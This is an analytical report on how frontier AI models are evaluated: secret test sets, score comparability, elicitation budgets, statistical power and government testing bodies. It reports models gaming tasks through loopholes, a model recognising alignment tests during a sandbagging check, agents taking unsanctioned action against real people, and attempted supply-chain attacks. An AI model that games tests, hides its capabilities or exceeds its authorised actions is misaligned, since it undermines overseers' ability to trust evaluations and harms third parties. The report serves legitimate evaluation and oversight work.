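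FrontierMath also shows how mistakes can survive in a secret test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had been faulty even though expert mathematicians had vetted them. Publishing the design would not have exposed these errors, because they were in the questions themselves. A secret test therefore needs outside reviewers who can see the questions and have no stake in the scores.

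Some mathematical tests don't need secret answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for its "Open Problems" project describes a set of problems that were unsolved at release, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI publishes the questions and sells access to the checking programs on the same terms to everyone. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 more problems whose solutions can be verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Developers can't memorise answers to unsolved problems, but a problem stops being useful as a test once someone publishes a solution. Few questions about safety have answers that a program can check so reliably.

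### How a developer's own servers expose the questions

Even an independent evaluator usually has to reveal its questions to the developer, because outsiders normally access a closed model through an API, which sends each question to the developer's servers. The developer's staff could then write their own answer key, even if the evaluator doesn't share one.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this part of a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator may need a model's weights, details of its training, or a version without safeguards. The developer wants to protect these from competitors and thieves, and to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to watch what the evaluator types.

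The problem has already affected published results. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

The simplest protection is a promise to delete the questions. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", meaning they don't store what customers send. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a company had kept its promise. An evaluator who demands stronger terms may lose access. Unlike FrontierMath's verbal agreement, a written contract would at least give the evaluator legal remedies if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

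Evaluators can also treat every question as exposed once they have used it, and write new ones. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. But new questions are expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Rewording old questions would be cheaper, but in the LeakScale experiment, models that had learned leaked answers kept almost all of their advantage after the questions were reworded.

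Fresh questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. If next year's model does better on next year's test, the model may have improved or the questions may be easier. Testers can check by reusing some old questions, but those may have leaked.

An evaluator can also run the model on a neutral company's computers. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, because it didn't want to send the questions to DeepSeek. The host's service failed so often that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the host with its weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what that side needs to know, but they expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

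Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret. But the systems that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test. The researchers knew of no way to prove that a developer had not recorded the questions.

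Secure enclaves, which are parts of a chip that the computer's owner cannot look inside, may be more promising. The developer could put in the model, the evaluator could put in the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Trask and others demonstrated this in 2024, but the evaluator could still see the model's architecture. The method also worked only for benchmarks, which don't give an investigator enough freedom to follow up a strange answer.

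A more modest improvement would be to give each version of a model a fixed identifier. Otherwise a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one. The identifier need not reveal how the model works, but someone would still have to check that the developer used it honestly.

### How much of the method to publish

Bucknall and colleagues think evaluators sometimes have good reason to hide their methods and measures as well as their questions. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen could write that software partly because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer may not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

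Hiding less of the content and more of the procedure also has a drawback, because outsiders who don't know what a test measures can't point out that it measures the wrong thing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the skills, the measures and the evidence for them, but withhold details that would let a model or its developer recognise a test. Using several measures also helps. If a developer knows that only the share of true matches that a system finds counts, as in Virginia's law, it can raise that share by accepting more false matches. An evaluator that also reports false matches would reveal this.

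Developers can also object that secrecy makes outside tests worse. After an early audit by ARC, the group that became METR, Anthropic's staff wrote that knowing more about the method would have let them help the auditors find more worrying behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather tell evaluators more about the model than show developers the test. This would make evaluators more independent, though they might waste time rediscovering what the company already knows.

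### Letting a neutral body run companies' private tests

AI companies run many useful tests only on their own models. Under one proposal, they would hand these tests to a neutral organisation, which would keep the questions secret, run the tests on every developer's models and publish the scores. Tests that could be handed over include Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents and the unpublished part of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Developers would submit each new model at least a week before release, and the organisation would commit in advance to publishing the results. If a company thought the standard set-up put its model at a disadvantage, the organisation could also test the model with the company's own tools and report both scores.

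Publishing a test's design while keeping its questions secret would make private tests much more useful to a government. An alarming result on one company's internal test may mean that its model is unusually dangerous, or just that its competitors have never tried the test. Running the same test on every company's model would show which is true.

The company that wrote the test would still have an advantage, because it knows the questions and may have spent months improving its model against them. It might also offer only the tests on which its models do well. Whoever runs the test could mark that company's score as not comparable and use the test mainly to compare the other companies. They could also require every participating company to contribute tests, so that no single company's choices dominated.

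Competitors would receive the questions through their own servers. A company might hesitate to share a valuable test if its rivals could record it, and a test containing dangerous biological or hacking material would need even stronger protection. Whoever runs the test would therefore need one of the protections that Bucknall and colleagues describe, or would have to accept that each test could be used this way only a few times.

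## What a common testing procedure has to fix

In autumn 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and got different scores. Singapore recorded 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the testers found the cause only after sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. Their programs set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. After the testers fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

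The three teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but here the cause was how much effort each team had put in, not a mistake. On a 100-point scale, the British team scored 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model.

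### The settings behind a score

Before comparing two results, a reader needs to know whether the testers made the same choices about eight things:

| Setting | What testers need to specify |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whose computers ran it |
| Safeguards | Whether refusal training and outside filters were on |
| Prompts | The instructions and worked examples |
| Tools | What the model could use, such as a web browser or a program for running code |
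| Attempts | How many tries the model had, and whether one success was enough |
| Compute | How much the model could read and write, counted in tokens (fragments of words) |
| Scoring | The answer key or rubric, and who or what applied it |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how long they had and what help they could use |

Even the model's name can be ambiguous. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed its weights to save memory. The AI Security Institute points out that human baselines also vary, depending on people's expertise, time limit, internet access and incentive to do well.

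The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise in which two models, E and F, attempted each hacking task ten times. On 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). A tester who averages all ten attempts will get a much lower score than one who counts any success. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

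The way a test is scored can change its result. In another part of the exercise, two AI judges decided whether models had behaved safely when asked to commit fraud or handle sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. Models can also inflate their results by cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a loophole, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

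In the July 2025 exercise, changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on the hacking scores, and the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. (UK AISI's web summary reverses the two models.) Testers can run quick trials on a few tasks to learn which settings need the most care for a particular model.

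The network's guide recommends always scoring every model in the same way, but it allows more flexibility in prompts and settings. Identical prompts are appropriate if the tester wants to know how models respond to those prompts. But if the tester wants to know what each model can do at its best, using a prompt that happens to suit one model will underestimate the others. Using the same procedure can therefore mean either giving every model the same prompts or putting the same effort into finding good prompts for each one.

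### How effort can move a model across a threshold

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. One tester uses the model as an ordinary customer would, gives it one attempt at each task and stops it after a million tokens. The model solves 40 tasks, refuses eight, runs out of tokens on 15 and fails the other 37. A second tester gets a version without refusal training and raises the limit to 50 million tokens. The model now also solves five of the tasks it had refused and nine on which it had run out of tokens, for a total of 54. Both scores are accurate, but only the second reaches the law's threshold.

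Real tests have shown large effects too. UK AISI built simulated computer networks for models to attack, and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by about the same amount, and found no sign of a plateau.

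A fixed limit also affects the longest tasks most, because they run out of tokens first. UK AISI still caps one of its sets of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The capped score is useful for following a trend, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

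For a rule about misuse, it is sensible to test with as much effort as a capable attacker might plausibly use. OpenAI suggests that testers also report the expected cost of each success. If one attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average. An attacker who can easily tell which attempt worked may find $400 cheap, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, OpenAI recommends calling the score a lower bound.

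Elicitation can also overstate an ability. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompts until the model does well on particular questions may have found prompts that work only for those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends trying out approaches on two to five questions, tuning on roughly 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. These proportions are only a starting point, and they leave very few questions for the final score if the test is small.

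### How many questions are enough

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, so every score depends partly on luck. If a model answers half of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ten points either way. The hypothetical model that solved 54 tasks could have a true success rate from 44% to 64%, so a regulator could not be confident that it had crossed the 50% threshold. If the tester had kept only 25 of the 100 tasks for the final score, the margin would be about 20 points.

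Comparing two models takes many more questions. Suppose that one model's true success rate is 50% and another's is 55%, and that each answers its own independent set of questions. The number of questions needed for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its "power", of detecting a real difference of this size. Giving both models the same questions is fairer, and it also reduces the number of questions needed, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 780 questions are enough.

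Repeated attempts only partly substitute for more questions, because they measure more precisely how well a model does on the tasks in the test but provide little information about the tasks that designers left out. In the July 2025 exercise, the first five attempts made the success rates more certain, but the next five barely helped. Cybench, one of the hacking benchmarks in that exercise, has only 40 tasks, so its margin of error can be as wide as 15 points no matter how often a model repeats them. Five related questions, such as questions about the same experiment, also provide less information than five independent ones.

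Better statistical methods can estimate uncertainty more precisely from the same data. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a method that estimates the difficulty of each question as well as each model's ability. In many cases, the method's uncertainty estimates were more precise than those from current techniques.

A margin of error would not have revealed the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K score, because it shows how precisely one tester measured something, not whether two testers measured the same thing. The American team's margin was half a point, but its score was 6.5 points away from Singapore's.

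### Whether the test measures the right thing

Testers could agree on every setting and use thousands of questions but still learn little about the danger that concerns a regulator if their test has low construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. For example, some mathematics benchmarks reuse exams that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

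Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well academic benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 to review in detail. They found that:

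- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some of these judgments are debatable. Two experts reviewed each of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out company tests that were not published at a conference, which probably include many of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards. It is strong evidence of weak practices in academic benchmarking, but it cannot show whether company tests are better or worse.

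In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in the same order. Tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly agreed, but tests of some safety concepts, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests, often agreed only weakly or even produced opposite rankings. Test format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did, especially when an AI judge marked the answers.

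One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning as much as bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

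Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are bad, because "bias" may cover several separate things. Either way, if a law simply requires companies to test for bias, each company can choose the benchmark that ranks its model highest.

The network's exercises suggest a similar gap between safety in conversation and safety in action. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a February 2025 exercise in which the network's members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The highest pass rates were around 99%. When the members tested models as agents that July, the highest pass rate for any language was about 57%. The two exercises used different models and covered different topics, so they don't measure the size of the gap. But they are a reason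 not to assume that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation will also refuse it when acting as an agent.

### The standards on offer

Several organisations have written guidance on parts of this problem, and most of it concerns what testers should disclose.

| Guidance | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Clear objectives, suitable benchmarks, and consistent ways of running the test and reporting the results |
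| The international network's guide | Automated tests by third-party evaluators | The same scoring for every model, separate questions for tuning, and full records of settings and answers |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation report | Who tested what and how, with what access and payment, and who reviewed the work |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports | What the test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions |
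| AI Evaluator Forum's operating conditions | Third-party evaluators | Among other things, disclosure of anyone who also works for the developer or a direct competitor |
| OpenAI's playbook | Third-party tests of abilities and safeguards | The claim under test, the set-up, the budget and checks for misleading results |

The NIST draft is voluntary, and its main readers are the technical staff who run tests. The network's guide builds on it and gives more detail on elicitation. It also tells evaluators to keep the model's full answers, the exact version of the test code and the name of the company that hosted the model. The three institutes needed much of this information to resolve their disagreement over GSM8K. But the guide, which is the most detailed common procedure, deliberately leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, propensities and how much a model helps a real person. These include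 many of the tests that matter most for a decision about severe risk.

Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, which can accompany any kind of test. On each card, evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions, admit the limits of their work and say when the result will go out of date, for example after the developer has trained the model further. Reporting currently varies a great deal, even within one company. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents from 2024 on a 0–2 scale, and the documents' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

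*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) scores developers' reports on disclosure. A report gets one point for each requirement it meets, half a point for each it partially meets and nothing for each it misses. Like the grades for Audit Cards, this score doesn't measure the quality of the test.

OpenAI's playbook is unusually specific about how a test's set-up should match the claim being made. To claim that a model lacks an ability, a tester should use the strongest credible set-up. To claim that one model is better than another, the tester should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To claim that safeguards work, the tester should attack them as a realistic adversary would. The playbook also asks testers to check whether a model is failing on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this in a situation where high scores might have stopped its release, and the model still answered correctly.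 But in 52% of cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised the situation as a test of its alignment, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it first appears.

OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models. It asks outside evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding tool, and suggests Codex as a possible common set-up for comparing different companies' models. The suggested version is open source, so others can inspect it, but it may still suit OpenAI's models better than its competitors'. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

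The network has done the most to find out whether testers in different countries can follow a common procedure. Its largest exercise, in July 2025, had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, but the United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. The network has agreed on more guidance since then, and its members plan to work on tests of agents next.

### Is it too early to standardise?

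One objection to a common procedure is that it could make today's immature methods permanent. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". NIST's outline for a proposed standard on AI testing recommends no specific methods because methods are changing too quickly. A NIST draft from August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, instead helps organisations design their own evaluations.

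A sensible token limit can quickly go out of date. In the July 2025 exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so an official writing a standard that summer might reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million. By May 2026, UK AISI was finding large gains between 10 million and 100 million tokens. UK AISI had warned that its 2025 result might not hold for more capable models, but a limit written into law is harder to revise than a warning in a technical report.

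A common method can also spread its mistakes to everyone who uses it. The three institutes discovered the fault in Singapore's GSM8K result because they had written their own programs and got different answers. If all three had used Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on a score more than six points too low, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

The usual reply is that governments can standardise reporting before they standardise the tests. Whichever test an evaluator uses, it can state the model version, the budget and the scoring method so that others can find its mistakes. Reporting standards are also easier to change. The STREAM team expects to update its standard as the science improves, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard partly to learn which requirements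 were hard to meet. Developers could use the same reports to state and defend the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to examine.

This reply is convincing but incomplete, and it already has some support. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members agree evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. Canada's AI safety institute recommends being as open as possible, except about dangerous datasets and successful ways of defeating safeguards. A government would still need some way to check the material withheld under those exceptions.

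But disclosure alone won't make two results comparable. If one company used a million tokens and another used 50 million, a regulator could learn from a good report that the scores can't be compared, but not which model is more dangerous. A regulator that needs to compare models could require two results for each, one from a common set-up and one from the strongest elicitation the evaluator can manage. The common result would show how models differ under the same conditions, and the other would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability. This approach costs more, and it still depends on someone making a serious effort at the second test.

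A common testing procedure can change without making old results useless. When METR expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new tasks and software. A government could do the same by giving each version of its procedure an expiry date and running a few older models on both the old and new versions. Developers would have to keep those older models available to testers.

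## Tests run by governments

Someone has to run a common procedure on every company's models. Government bodies have an advantage because taxpayers fund them and they don't sell AI. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have such a body. The British and American bodies depend on voluntary agreements with companies, whereas EU officials can demand access by law.

### Which tests a government should build

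Governments can use tests that others write. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, describes four ways to develop a test: a government can write it alone, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside organisation, or leave the job to an AI company. The paper proposes nine criteria and a two-step process for identifying which candidates are capable of developing the test and which are suitable.

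Government laboratories may be the only organizations that know enough to write a test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so capability nearly decides who should write it. It is harder to decide who should test how much a model speeds up its own developer's research. The developer has the data and the skills, but also an interest in the result. A grant to outsiders might work better if the developer let them see the data.

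Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between developing a test and running it can blur. If a company writes a test for a government to run, the company has still decided what the test measures. They also want governments to support a market of outside evaluators by providing public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help in reaching agreements with AI companies. UK AISI already does some of this. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in 2024 it offered bounties for new tests.

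Governments can also use secret intelligence, which few private evaluators are allowed to see. The AI Security Institute points out that determining how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. For example, if an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group failed at a particular laboratory step, a government tester can check whether the group would have succeeded with a model's help.

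### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI cannot force a company to submit a model. According to its 2025 review, it relies on agreements between the British government and developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and on a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Voluntary access can still be extensive, as when Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

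The institute tests whether models could help people carry out chemical, biological or computer attacks, whether AI agents can escape human oversight, and how well safeguards work. It also studies effects on society, such as whether models can manipulate people's beliefs. In 2024 it described three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to the next:

| Level | Methods | Time needed |
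|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | One to two weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

This saves effort, but if a simple test missed a danger, evaluators would stop investigating too early. The institute said that how well results at one level predict results at the next is an open question.

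Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 are an example of what it publishes. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the hardest set of hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in two of ten attempts. No model completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls.

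Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same simulation. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that it succeeded once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, so these results alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is better than Kimi K3.

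The difference was much clearer in another part of the Kimi K3 test, and far too large to be due to chance. Leading American models achieved full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

UK AISI also publishes findings that companies may not welcome. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has also reported its own failures. It disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and described the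 changes it had made to its own security. A government that tests dangerous abilities therefore has to protect the public from its own tests. These reports are good evidence that the institute can publish bad news, although outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

### The American testing centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, took its present role in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too depends on voluntary agreements. Under earlier ones, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company.

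Google, Microsoft and xAI have also signed agreements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it might do about a bad result. CAISI oversees a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which concentrates on computer security, biological risks and chemical weapons.

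The US centre has about $15 million in funding for 2026, according to Transformer, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report (Burke, 2026), leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

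CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of its most detailed recent publications. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on July 8. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This put it about six months behind the American frontier overall and about four months behind in hacking. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison did.

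CAISI combines the results of many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91% of the time. The full report describes the benchmarks, the set-up and the scoring method, so outsiders can criticise the procedure. It also states that CAISI used test results from Z.ai as well as its own.

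CAISI's good testing has not given it much influence. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reports that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had far more effect on the decision. The government can evidently restrict a model even though its testing scheme is voluntary.

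Transformer also found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This may understate CAISI's work, since companies write the cards and CAISI can report problems privately.

### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position of the three. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are not enough to decide. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.

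The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. If a company refuses access, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, a company cannot avoid an awkward test by declining to take part, whereas the British and American bodies have to negotiate. The article gives the AI Office the power to investigate but doesn't require it to test every model, to test before release or to use the same procedure each time. The Act also obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so they cannot publish everything they find.

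### Executive Order 14409

The United States has taken a different approach to its most capable models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a secret test of how well models can attack computer systems. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full order. The process should work like this:

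1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lead the development of a classified benchmarking process and the choice of a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
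4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find important risks. The order also provides no new money.

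Thirty days is short for a difficult evaluation. A government that followed UK AISI's three levels one after another would spend two to four weeks on the first two, leaving little or no time for the third. Testers could start the third level earlier, but they would then do some of that slow work on models that turned out not to need it.

The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model unusually good at helping people make biological weapons would not reach the threshold unless it was also good at attacking computers. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but those tests don't determine which models the order covers.

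### A standard test that the public cannot see

The order required officials to design the voluntary framework by August 1. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House still hadn't published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

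Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer would have to limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a highly secure environment and record who had access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The government encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the final product, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

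The framework excludes open-weight models. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, open models could gain the abilities that the government reviewed in a closed model within months, without a review. The delay may be longer for the most serious attacks, since GLM-5.2 achieved no full exploits in the joint test. Nextgov's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) suggests that the NSA would prefer wider coverage.

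The NSA could standardise its benchmark without publishing any of its questions, scores or thresholds. Officials would then have comparable results, which are most of what they need to decide whether a model requires special handling.

Other people would gain much less. A state legislature could not write a law that took effect at the NSA's threshold, because nobody could tell from the law which models it covered. Outside researchers could not check the tests for mistakes, and expert-written tests can contain many, as FrontierMath did. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its own model did while its customers and the public did not.

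The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to hide test questions, but it is much harder to justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the number of models that officials have reviewed. NIST's face recognition programme has kept its test photographs secret for years while publishing its procedures and results.

### Who checks the NSA's judgment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that without outside validation, nobody with the right technical expertise can catch an error. The order spreads the work more widely than this suggests, because the Treasury Department and CISA help to develop the benchmark and the director must consult several other officials. But all of them work for the same president, and none is responsible for checking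 the result independently.

As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and computer security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

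The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model could be valuable to a company, and the order doesn't specify how officials should decide who gets it.

An extra assessor would take time and money. The federation thinks the cost is manageable because the research centres already work under defence contracts. The proposal would make technical mistakes easier to catch and avoid dependence on AI companies. It would do less about political pressure, since the assessors would depend on the Defense Department for their work and would probably have to keep their findings secret.

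### Political influence over the testers

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and praised the centre's earlier reports on security flaws in Chinese models.

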